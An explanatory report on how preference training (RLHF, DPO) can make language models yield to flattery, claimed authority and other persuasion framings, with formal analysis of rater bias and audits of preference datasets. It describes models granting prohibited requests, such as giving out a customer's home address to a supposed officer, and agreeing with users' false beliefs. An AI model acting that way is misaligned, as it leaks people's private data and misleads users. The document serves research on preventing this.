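# Training language models to keep to safety policies under flattery, claimed authority and social pressure

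## What preference training is and what counts as a socially framed request

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which a developer adjusts its behavior using judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it to make models helpful and to make them follow a safety policy, which is the developer's set of rules on what a model should decline, limit or answer with care. Users can sometimes get around such a policy without technical skill. A model may decline a plain request but grant it when the user flatters the model, claims a rank or appeals to a friendship. It is not settled whether preference training can prevent this, or whether the raters (the people who supply the judgments) resist such appeals themselves.

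A framed request is a plain request with a social cue added. For example, an online shop might use a language model to answer messages and look up orders. Someone who asks the model for the home address of the customer who placed a certain order is making a plain request. Someone who asks for the same address after telling the model that it is the kindest and cleverest support agent they have ever dealt with is making a framed request. So is someone who asks for the address and says they are a police officer working on a case. This last request relies on claimed authority, which is a statement of rank, expertise or permission that the model cannot check.

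The first two should get the same answer, because praise has no bearing on whether the asker may have the address. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, barred responses to requests for private information about people, even when the information is somewhere online. In its example, a user asks for the home addresses of a firm's employees, and the model declines and suggests another way to reach the firm. The shop's assistant could likewise decline and offer to pass on a message. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the ranking of instructions was basically unchanged, but that the explanation of the top-level rules' purpose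 put more emphasis on private personal information.

The police officer is a harder case because police sometimes do have a right to such records. Companies usually have a separate route for these requests. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), which covers data about its own users, requires officers to file through a dedicated portal and produce valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant. The company may also release data in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but the officer must still give a name and explain why there is no time for legal process. A shop with similar rules would want its assistant to decline in the chat and direct the officer to whoever handles legal requests. The assistant does not need to determine whether the officer is genuine, because this response is right either way.

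### How a developer trains a model

The developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a pretrained model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Raters have not yet judged any of the model's outputs at this stage, but the training text is full of people deferring to experts and returning favors. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models pick up those patterns along with the language.

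In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses. For the shop, the examples might include requests for customer data, each followed by a courteous refusal. The model learns how a conversation goes and what a good refusal looks like, but the examples don't include worse responses marked as worse.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that contrast. It trains the model to score well on a reward model learned from human comparisons, in three steps:

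1. **Comparisons.** The model writes two responses to one prompt and a rater marks the better one. The two responses and the label form a preference pair. For the flattering request above, one response might thank the user and give the address, while the other thanks the user and declines.
2. **Reward model.** The developer trains a second model on many such pairs to give each response a score, r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
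3. **Optimization.** The developer adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher on average, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each response the quantity to maximize is roughly r − β × drift, where drift measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones and β sets the price of moving.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model learns from human approval, not from a direct measure of what is good, so a model can gain reward by exploiting the difference. A strong penalty limits how much a bias among raters can change the model, but it also limits how far good comparisons can remove a bad habit the model already had.

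Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A developer can use it where RLHF would otherwise go, after supervised fine-tuning. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the method increases

β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]

where p is a response's probability under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the starting model. In words, A should gain ground on B, with both measured from where they began. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it is no less exposed to the raters' judgment. If the pairs favor responses that gave in to flattery, DPO teaches the model to give in.

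Developers now often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which Lambert describes as the newest of the main methods used after pretraining. A finished model has therefore been through several kinds of training, and we can't tell from its behavior alone which of them made it give in to social pressure.

### The kinds of framing

Meincke and colleagues take their framings from the seven principles of persuasion in *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is also a co-author of the study. Their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), used a mild request in which the user asks the model to call them a jerk. For each principle, the researchers wrote a control prompt and a framed one.

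| Framing | What it draws on | Control prompt | Framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts and officials | Someone who knows nothing about AI said the model would help | A world-famous AI developer said so |
| Liking and flattery | Readiness to help people who praise us or resemble us | The user praises humans | The user praises the model |
| Commitment | The wish to stay consistent with an earlier step | The user asks outright | The user first asks for a milder insult and gets it |
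| Reciprocity | The sense that one should return a favor | The user spent a little time helping the model | The user spent all their time helping it |
| Scarcity | The pull of a chance that will soon be gone | The model has unlimited time to help | The model has 60 seconds |
| Social proof | The habit of doing what others do | 8% of other models agreed | 92% of other models agreed |
| Unity | Loyalty to family or group | The user feels misunderstood | The user adds that the model is like family |

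Matching the prompts this way keeps length and tone roughly equal, so a difference in responses is more likely to come from the cue. However, several controls include an assurance that the user does not mind being insulted, and the social-proof control mentions that some models complied. In these cases the comparison is between a stronger cue and a weaker one, which may understate the cue's effect relative to a plain request.

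"Authority" covers different kinds of request. In the table, the user passes on an expert's assurance, and in one 2026 prompt, Marie Curie asks the model the question in an imagined scene. Neither is quite the same as a user claiming to be a police officer, so a result for one kind of authority may not hold for another.

Not every social element of a request counts as framing in this sense. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which classifies the ways AI agents sway one another, excludes ordinary politeness, plain factual argument and accurate citation of rules from its definition of persuasion. It classifies a threat tied to the other side's decision separately, as coercion. These boundaries are sensible, but accuracy is difficult to judge in a chat. If the supposed officer cites a law as entitling the police to the address, the model may be unable to tell whether the citation is correct.

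### Three questions about yielding

Discussions of preference training often run three questions together.

To find out whether raters reward yielding, researchers look at preference pairs in which one response gives in and the other does not, and count how often raters prefer the one that gives in.

Whether training makes a model yield to socially framed requests is a causal question, so the natural test is to compare the same model before and after a given training stage. Testing only the finished model cannot show whether training caused the behavior.

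A developer may be able to train a model to keep to its safety policies under social pressure by using data chosen for that purpose. The test is to train the model on such data and then try framings that were not in it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Raters might slightly prefer responses that yield, but the drift penalty or other pairs that reward refusal might cancel the effect. A model might yield because of its pretraining text even if no rater ever rewarded yielding. If ordinary comparisons do make models yield, training with the same algorithm on better comparisons might undo the damage.

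In their 2026 persuasion study, Meincke and colleagues suggest two plausible sources for what they observed, human text and raters' taste for polite and cooperative responses, but acknowledge that they do not know exactly why persuasion works. In their 2023 review, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user when the right response is a correction or a refusal. They noted that sycophancy also appears in models that have only been pretrained, and that RLHF had not cured it and sometimes made it worse.

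### Agreeing with a falsehood and granting a prohibited request

Sycophancy, defined that way, includes both agreeing with false claims and complying with prohibited requests. An assistant agrees with a false claim if a customer insists that a parcel arrived on Thursday and it goes along, although the shop's records show Tuesday. It complies with a prohibited request if it gives out another customer's address. The first response is judged by whether it is true and the second by whether it follows a rule, so giving out the address is a failure even if the address is correct.

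There are a few reasons to expect evidence on one to be a weak guide to the other:

- Raters need different knowledge. To mark down a false agreement they have to know the fact or look it up, and a confident tone can mislead them, as Casper and colleagues note. To mark down a disclosure they have to know the policy.
- Developers can train refusals directly, with examples for each prohibited category. False claims can be about anything, so no list of examples comes close to covering them.
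- The temptation differs. Agreeing with a false claim pleases the user at the cost of accuracy, whereas a prohibited request may have an answer that is accurate, useful and exactly what the user wanted.

A general tendency to seek approval could still drive both behaviors, in which case training against one might help with the other. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires measuring both in the same model. The two behaviors can also occur together. An assistant that wrongly accepts that the user is a police officer has agreed with a false claim, and it may hand over the address as a result.

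### When a stated role or reason should matter

Training a model to ignore the context of a request would be a mistake. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. The user might be lying about being a shopkeeper, but OpenAI accepted that risk because it considered it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused, and it left such abuse to its usage policies. Context can also make the right answer stricter. The same document allows a model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry exercise but requires it to refuse if the user wants the figure to buy explosives.

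In the shop, the obvious case is a customer who asks for the address on their own order. The assistant can give them the address if the shop's software has logged them in and passed that fact to the model.

Roughly, users can supply facts about their situation but cannot change the rules. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models not to let a user's moral or logical arguments affect how they interpret higher-ranking instructions. When a rule depends on a fact that only the user can vouch for, the developer has to decide how far to trust the user's word, based on what a liar could gain. General advice on shoplifting is of little use to a thief, but a home address could be very useful to a stalker. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to political persuasion. The model should decline to tailor arguments to a voter who asks for them, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the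 person they want to manipulate.

Training data should include cases where the policy is to believe a user's stated profession. If every preference pair with a stated profession in the prompt rewards refusal, the model may learn to distrust such claims in general, including in those cases.

### Two errors

The first error is giving out what the policy says to withhold. The compliance rate is the share of responses that make this error, and the effect of a framing is the compliance rate for framed requests minus the rate for plain ones. The second error is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the policy allows. Measuring both errors requires separate sets of prompts, because the first can occur only on prohibited requests and the second only on permitted ones.

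OpenAI's 2025 examples treat both refusing a request the model should answer and answering one it should refuse as failures. If a user asks for the phone number of the mayor of Toronto, a model that refuses on privacy grounds is in violation, because the office number is public. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal cell phone number, the model should decline.

Compliance is hard to count because responses are often neither a full answer nor a refusal. In 2026, Meincke and colleagues classified responses as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance. In the shop example, a partial answer might give the street but not the house number. Counting partial answers as compliance raises the compliance rate, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

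Suppose the shop's assistant gives out addresses in 5 of 100 plain requests and 30 of 100 framed ones, and further training lowers the second figure to 5. The shop may well prefer the old version if the training also makes the assistant turn away 40 of 100 customers who politely ask when their own parcel will arrive. The number of needless refusals worth accepting to prevent one disclosure depends on the setting. A needless refusal usually delays a shop customer by a few minutes, whereas a leaked address cannot be taken back. On a service that gives first-aid advice, a needless refusal could cause an injury, so the developer should tolerate far fewer of them.

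## Formal analysis: how a bias among raters shapes the trained model

A slight preference among raters for responses that yield to the user can produce a model that yields far more often than it did before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which this happens. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies, and their experiments test only that. Their central theorem also covers any other behavior that can be scored in a response, including giving out something a safety policy withholds.

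### How optimization changes behavior

RLHF trains a model to maximize the reward of its responses minus β times the model's drift from its starting point. The analysis is easier to follow in terms of optimization strength, s = 1/β. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength itself.) The higher the strength, the further training moves the model from its starting point toward high-reward responses.

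Suppose training could set the probability of every response freely. For each prompt, the best possible result would then be

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(s × r(y)) / Z

where p₀(y) is the starting probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

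Theorem 1 follows from this formula. Let g be any bounded measure of behavior, such as 1 for a response that yields and 0 for one that does not. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(s × r)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's responses to the prompt. The behavior becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means responses that show the behavior tend to have higher exponentiated rewards, whatever the reason.

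For a yes-or-no behavior, the sign of the covariance depends on two averages: m₁, the average of e^(s × r) among responses that yield, and m₀, the same average among responses that don't. Yielding increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimization is weak (s is small), e^(s × r) is close to 1 + s × r, so comparing average rewards is enough. The yielding rate then changes by roughly s × q × (1 − q) × gap, where q is the rate before training and gap is the reward gap, the average reward of responses that yield minus that of responses that don't.

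The factor q × (1 − q) is largest when the starting model yields half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never yields. A biased reward therefore does little harm to a model that reliably gives the correct answer whatever the user believes. A model that almost always yields is also hard to improve through this kind of training, because it produces few good responses to reinforce.

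### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Only mixed preference pairs, in which one response yields and the other does not, can push the reward model's scores for yielding and non-yielding responses apart. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias with a mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the average, across mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the yielding response. The reward gap equals this statistic if the number of comparisons is unlimited and raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula linking preferences to score differences.

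In the example of the customer who is wrong about the day a parcel arrived, the starting assistant agrees with the customer in 30% of its responses, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 55% of mixed pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all agreeing responses have one score and all correcting responses another. The reward gap is then log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

At strength 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^0.20, or 1.22. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.52, so the assistant agrees about 34% of the time. At strength 5, the multiplier is 2.73 and the odds rise to 1.17. The assistant then agrees, and so gives the wrong date, about 54% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split.

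If raters instead prefer the agreeing response in 45% of mixed pairs, the gap is −0.20 and the same procedure strengthens correction:

| Optimization strength | Yielding rate if raters prefer yielding in 55% of mixed pairs | Yielding rate if they prefer it in 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that random mistakes cancel out as the dataset grows, but a bias that many raters share does not. The paper proposes that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested that hypothesis, but the point about averaging holds for any shared bias.

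DPO has the same weakness, because its objective has the same exponential solution. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, demonstrated this with a planted bias. They signed each response with a first name and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favored certain names by about one point of reward, enough for the favored name to win about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The models used the favored names about half the time before DPO and 96 to 99% of the time after it. The experiment shows how far training can exaggerate a preference unrelated to quality, though it did not test false beliefs or harmful requests.

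### Why a majority preference does not settle the direction

The reward gap can be negative even if raters usually prefer the yielding response. Log-odds give a near-unanimous judgment much more weight than a close one, so a few yielding responses that raters almost always reject can outweigh many that raters narrowly prefer.

Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing responses politely concede the delivery date and win 60% of their mixed pairs. The other one in ten also accuse the courier of faking the record and win only 1%. Overall, raters prefer the agreeing response in about 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average log-odds can be negative for any majority short of unanimity.

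The sign of the gap is not decisive either, because it determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak. In the courier example, a developer who looked only at the average gap would expect an improvement, but yielding starts to rise once the optimization strength passes about 0.1 and reaches 37% at strength 1. By then, training has almost eliminated the accusations but made the polite concessions more common.

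Strong optimization can also reduce yielding. Shapira and colleagues construct another case in which a few non-yielding responses score far above all other responses. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 5 and the rest score 0. From a starting rate of 30%, yielding rises to 31% at strength 0.5 and then falls to 12% at strength 1. This suggests that a few excellent corrections could reduce yielding more than many adequate ones, provided that the starting model sometimes produces them and the reward model scores them highly.

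### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor yielding by adding user pressure to factual questions. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In the other, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a model to support the user's view, and 64 correcting responses by instructing the same model to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, the largest nearly 20 times the size of the smallest.

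The reward gap was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer. The reward models therefore scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts, which doesn't fit the idea that human feedback always rewards agreement. But on about a third of prompts, a developer using them would still be training the model in the wrong direction, toward agreement.

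The instructions may also have made responses that support the user sound more encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect tone. Some prompts also had no correct answer. In one printed example, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue.

The second test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is a cheap way to apply optimization pressure without retraining anything. Theorem 3 gives its effect exactly:

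change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. In the parcel example, where every agreeing response outscores every correction, the best of four responses is an agreeing one unless all four are corrections. The yielding rate is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Real scores overlap, so the change would usually be smaller.

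Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of their reward gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's responses. As N grew, yielding increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one, as predicted. Some link was expected because the same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting. The result is still useful because it shows that a gap measured on specially instructed responses also predicts how selection affects another model's ordinary responses. The researchers also compared a single pair of models, in which the version that had gone through reinforcement learning yielded more often than the supervised fine-tuned version.

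### Idealizations

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and optimization that reaches the exponential solution exactly. With limited data, the learned gap may differ from the raters' true leaning. Telling a 55% preference from an even split takes several hundred mixed pairs, so a small audit could easily miss a bias that has a large effect after training.

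Raters' choices may also not fit any single scale of scores. For example, they might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the bias statistic and the reward gap can then have opposite signs, but prove that a large enough statistic still guarantees a positive gap. This condition is hard to meet. If all the preferences lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.20 is enough only when the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by less than about 1.8 percentage points on average.

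Optimization may also fail to reach the exponential solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent that solution, strong optimization tends to concentrate the model on a few high-scoring outputs. The theory treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so behavior learned on one kind of prompt can spread to others. The predicted direction of change is therefore more reliable than the predicted size, and the percentages in the parcel example are only illustrative.

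### Subtracting a penalty from responses that yield

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the raters' data alone and changes the reward. The developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. This shrinks m₁ by a factor of e^(−s × λ). The yielding rate stays where it started if the two groups end up level:

e^(−s × λ) × m₁ = m₀, so λ = (1/s) × log(m₁ / m₀)

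If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the parcel example, m₁ / m₀ is e^(s × 0.20), so λ is 0.20 at any strength, the same as the reward gap. With this penalty, agreeing and correcting responses have equal rewards, so the odds of agreeing stay at 0.43 and the assistant still agrees 30% of the time after training.

Theorem 6 shows that, among all models that yield no more than the starting model, the penalized one is the closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced. The penalty doesn't alter the relative probabilities of two corrections, so the model still learns courtesy if raters preferred the more courteous one. The researchers proved this but did not train a model with the penalty. They recommend a single penalty for all prompts because calculating one for each would be impractical. A single penalty keeps yielding steady only on average, so the model may yield more on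 some prompts and less on others.

Returning to 30% leaves in place whatever deference the model had picked up before RLHF, and a shop would presumably want a much lower rate. At strength 5, a larger penalty of about 0.62 would bring the rate down to 5%.

The developer cannot determine the target rate from the comparisons alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every rater's bias toward a feature rises by the same amount, and the feature's true reward falls by that amount, the predicted votes do not change. A 55% preference for agreeing responses might therefore reflect a bias or something valuable about those responses. Their version of DPO removed 81 to 95% of the planted shift toward certain names, but it requires the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance and either accept the starting model's rate or choose another. For prohibited requests, the developer can take the target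 rate from the safety policy.

### Detecting the responses to penalize

The penalty works only if the developer can identify yielding responses during training. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the agreeing responses in the parcel example but misses the 20% that agree only by implication. At strength 5, the 0.20 penalty then lets the agreement rate rise to 37% instead of holding it at 30%, and the implicit share of agreeing responses grows from 20% to 41%. At strength 10, the assistant agrees about half the time, mostly by implication. A detector that mistakes permitted help for yielding would also train the model to over-refuse.

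Even people find these judgments difficult. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators classified 48 interactions using the same written rubric, and pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on average. An automated grader can do about as well on some material. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues built one to flag inappropriate agreement, and it matched human labels on about 92% of items. However, a grader that is accurate on a fixed set of responses may become less accurate once training starts to favor the responses it misjudges.

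Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this form. Their detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, trained on about 400 examples. They subtracted a constant multiple of its sycophancy score from the reward. A probe trained only on opinion questions flagged all agreement, even with plainly true statements, so they added questions with right and wrong answers.

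They tested the penalty on feedback about poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. This test measures whether the model adjusts its feedback to suit the user, and it involves no harmful requests. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses. With the unmodified reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, the feedback depended more on the user's taste as N increased, but with the penalized reward it depended less. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

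Later work suggests that the approach does not always transfer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24 to 63% of the time. The researchers then tried to delete the direction for agreement in each model's activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. This result suggests that reward models do not cleanly separate yielding from justified agreement, although deleting a direction is less precise than subtracting a score.

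Yielding may also be hard to see in any single response. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and that penalizing individual answers did not help. Penalizing the model's internal sycophancy direction during DPO kept sycophancy from rising and preserved the other gains from training. If a bias consists of many slight differences in tone, a detector that scores one response at a time could miss most of it.

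### Who labels the responses

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and think the response is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because the prompt then reflects the rater's own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models trained on labels from the people who wrote the prompts are more sycophantic than models trained on labels from independent raters.

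They did not test this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement varies across datasets with different raters and instructions, but those datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. A proper test would have authors and independent raters label the same pairs.

Another option is to replace human raters with a model, and Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports feedback based on written rules or model oversight. The evidence is mixed. Starling-RM did not reward sycophancy, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that one reason may be that it was trained only on synthetic preferences. But *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gave sycophancy a positive weight after learning from the preferences of Gemma, an open model from Google, even though Gemma chose under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. Because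 that reward model scores named behaviors separately, a developer could forbid a positive weight on sycophancy, but this fix also depends on measuring sycophancy accurately.

### Applying the result to framed requests

Theorem 1 holds for any bounded behavior, so g can also mark whether a response gives out a customer's home address. This is an application of the theorem, and Shapira and colleagues did not test prohibited requests, flattery or claimed authority.

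Training can create a framing effect even if raters usually prefer refusal for both plain and framed requests, as long as their preference is weaker for the framed ones. Suppose the shop's assistant initially gives out the address in 30% of responses, whether or not the user adds praise. Raters prefer the disclosure in 20% of mixed pairs for plain requests and 45% for flattering ones, perhaps because refusing someone so friendly seems rude. Both reward gaps are negative, at −1.39 and −0.20, so training reduces disclosure in both cases. At strength 1, the compliance rate falls to 10% for plain requests and 26% for framed ones. The framing made no difference before training, but now it adds 16 percentage points. At strength 5, the rate is below 0.1% for plain requests and 14% for framed ones.

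A developer who tested only plain requests would think the problem was solved. To catch the difference, the developer has to measure the reward gap separately for plain and framed versions of the same request. Audits of preference data give more direct evidence than the theory does about whether real raters relax their standards in this way.

The choice of raters could matter even more here than it does for false beliefs. Users who want the address have a reason to prefer the response that contains it, whatever they believe about the rules, so their ratings would be a poor guide. Independent raters with a written policy don't have that reason. If they preferred disclosure in only 5% of mixed pairs, with or without the praise, both compliance rates would fall to about 2% at strength 1, and training would add no framing effect.

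## Audits of human preference data: what raters reward

The best-known evidence that raters lean toward responses that yield to the user comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants often went along with users' mistakes and adjusted their feedback to users' tastes. Developers had trained all five using human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the human feedback.

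Sharma and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference pairs that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers. They used only the helpfulness part of the dataset and not the harmlessness part, so their results concern agreement with users' views rather than compliance with harmful requests. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response, if the two responses were otherwise equal.

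Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held out from fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

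A response that matches the user's views therefore wins at most about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one that doesn't. That is close to the 55% in the parcel example, so it could matter under strong optimization. But the regression uses the same feature for matching a user's preferences, such as respecting a wish for a vegetarian recipe, and matching a user's beliefs, such as endorsing a false belief about vaccines. A developer would want to keep these apart.

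A second experiment compared agreement with correction directly. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then produced a response that convincingly agreed, a correction without details, and a helpful correction that explained why the user was wrong. Each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model, so they were unusually polished.

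Claude 2's reward model scored a response that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a helpful correction above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each agreeing response with the helpful correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

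These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no obvious reason to want agreement. They made more errors as difficulty increased, which suggests that they often couldn't tell which response was right. Such errors may be less of a problem for prohibited requests, where raters need to know the policy instead. The 95% figure describes a reward model, not people, and comes from a comparison with corrections that gave no explanation.

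### Warmth, hedging and accepting the premise

Many users ask for advice without stating a belief that can be checked. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of users' desired self-image. They used GPT-4o to mark whether a response validated the user's emotions, whether it was indirect (suggesting things instead of saying what to do), and whether it accepted the premise of the question. They call accepting the premise "framing sycophancy", which is unrelated to framing a request with praise or claimed authority.

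They applied these measures to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets and to 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from each part. The table gives the share of responses with each trait.

| Data | Trait | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | Validates emotions | 38% | 33% |
| | Indirect | 58% | 54% |
| | Accepts the premise | 18% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Validates emotions | 4% | 4% |
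| | Indirect | 45% | 51% |
| | Accepts the premise | 79% | 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Validates emotions | 6% | 4% |
| | Indirect | 49% | 31% |
| | Accepts the premise | 31% | 49% |

On advice requests, the differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, at five and four percentage points. They might be smaller in ordinary training pairs, because in two of the three datasets, the researchers compared only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

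Validation is also an imperfect sign of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, points out that ELEPHANT's validation measure counts any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. So some of the five-point difference could come from raters who like a kind tone and would be just as happy with a kind correction.

The effect is much larger within the two parts of HH-RLHF. Preferred responses accept the premise 19 points more often than rejected ones in the helpfulness part and 18 points less often in the harmlessness part. These differences cancel out across the whole dataset, where preferred and rejected responses both accept the premise 55% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attribute the harmlessness result to the many refusals among the preferred responses.

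These rates limit how often raters can have chosen the accepting response in mixed pairs, where one response accepted the premise and the other challenged it. In the harmlessness part, the preferred response accepted the premise in 31% of all pairs, so raters chose an accepting response over a challenging one in at most 31%. If they did so in the full 31%, they made the opposite choice in 49%. Raters therefore chose the accepting response in at most 31 of every 80 mixed pairs, or 39%. In the helpfulness part, the same reasoning shows that they chose it in at least 66% of mixed pairs.

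When their task was to judge harm, crowdworkers mostly favored responses that pushed back. This is the closest these audits come to measuring compliance with harmful requests, and it is fairly encouraging, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers checked their measure against human labels on a different kind of material, and a response can accept a premise without giving out anything a policy prohibits. They also did not separate prompts that included praise or a claimed rank from prompts that didn't.

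### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to fix the main weakness of the earlier analyses, which did not separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Their automated grader first extracts each claim the user makes and judges how well the evidence supports it, labeling it valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or impossible to verify. The grader then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If the response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, the grader flags the response for inappropriate agreement.

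One of their worked examples involves a user whose landlord ignored black mold for six months while the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. The grader is meant to accept a response that sympathizes with the anger but explains that fake reviews are different from an honest warning, and to flag one that sympathizes without objecting to the plan.

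The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' responses; and Community Alignment, which was built to study how values differ among people in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

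| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

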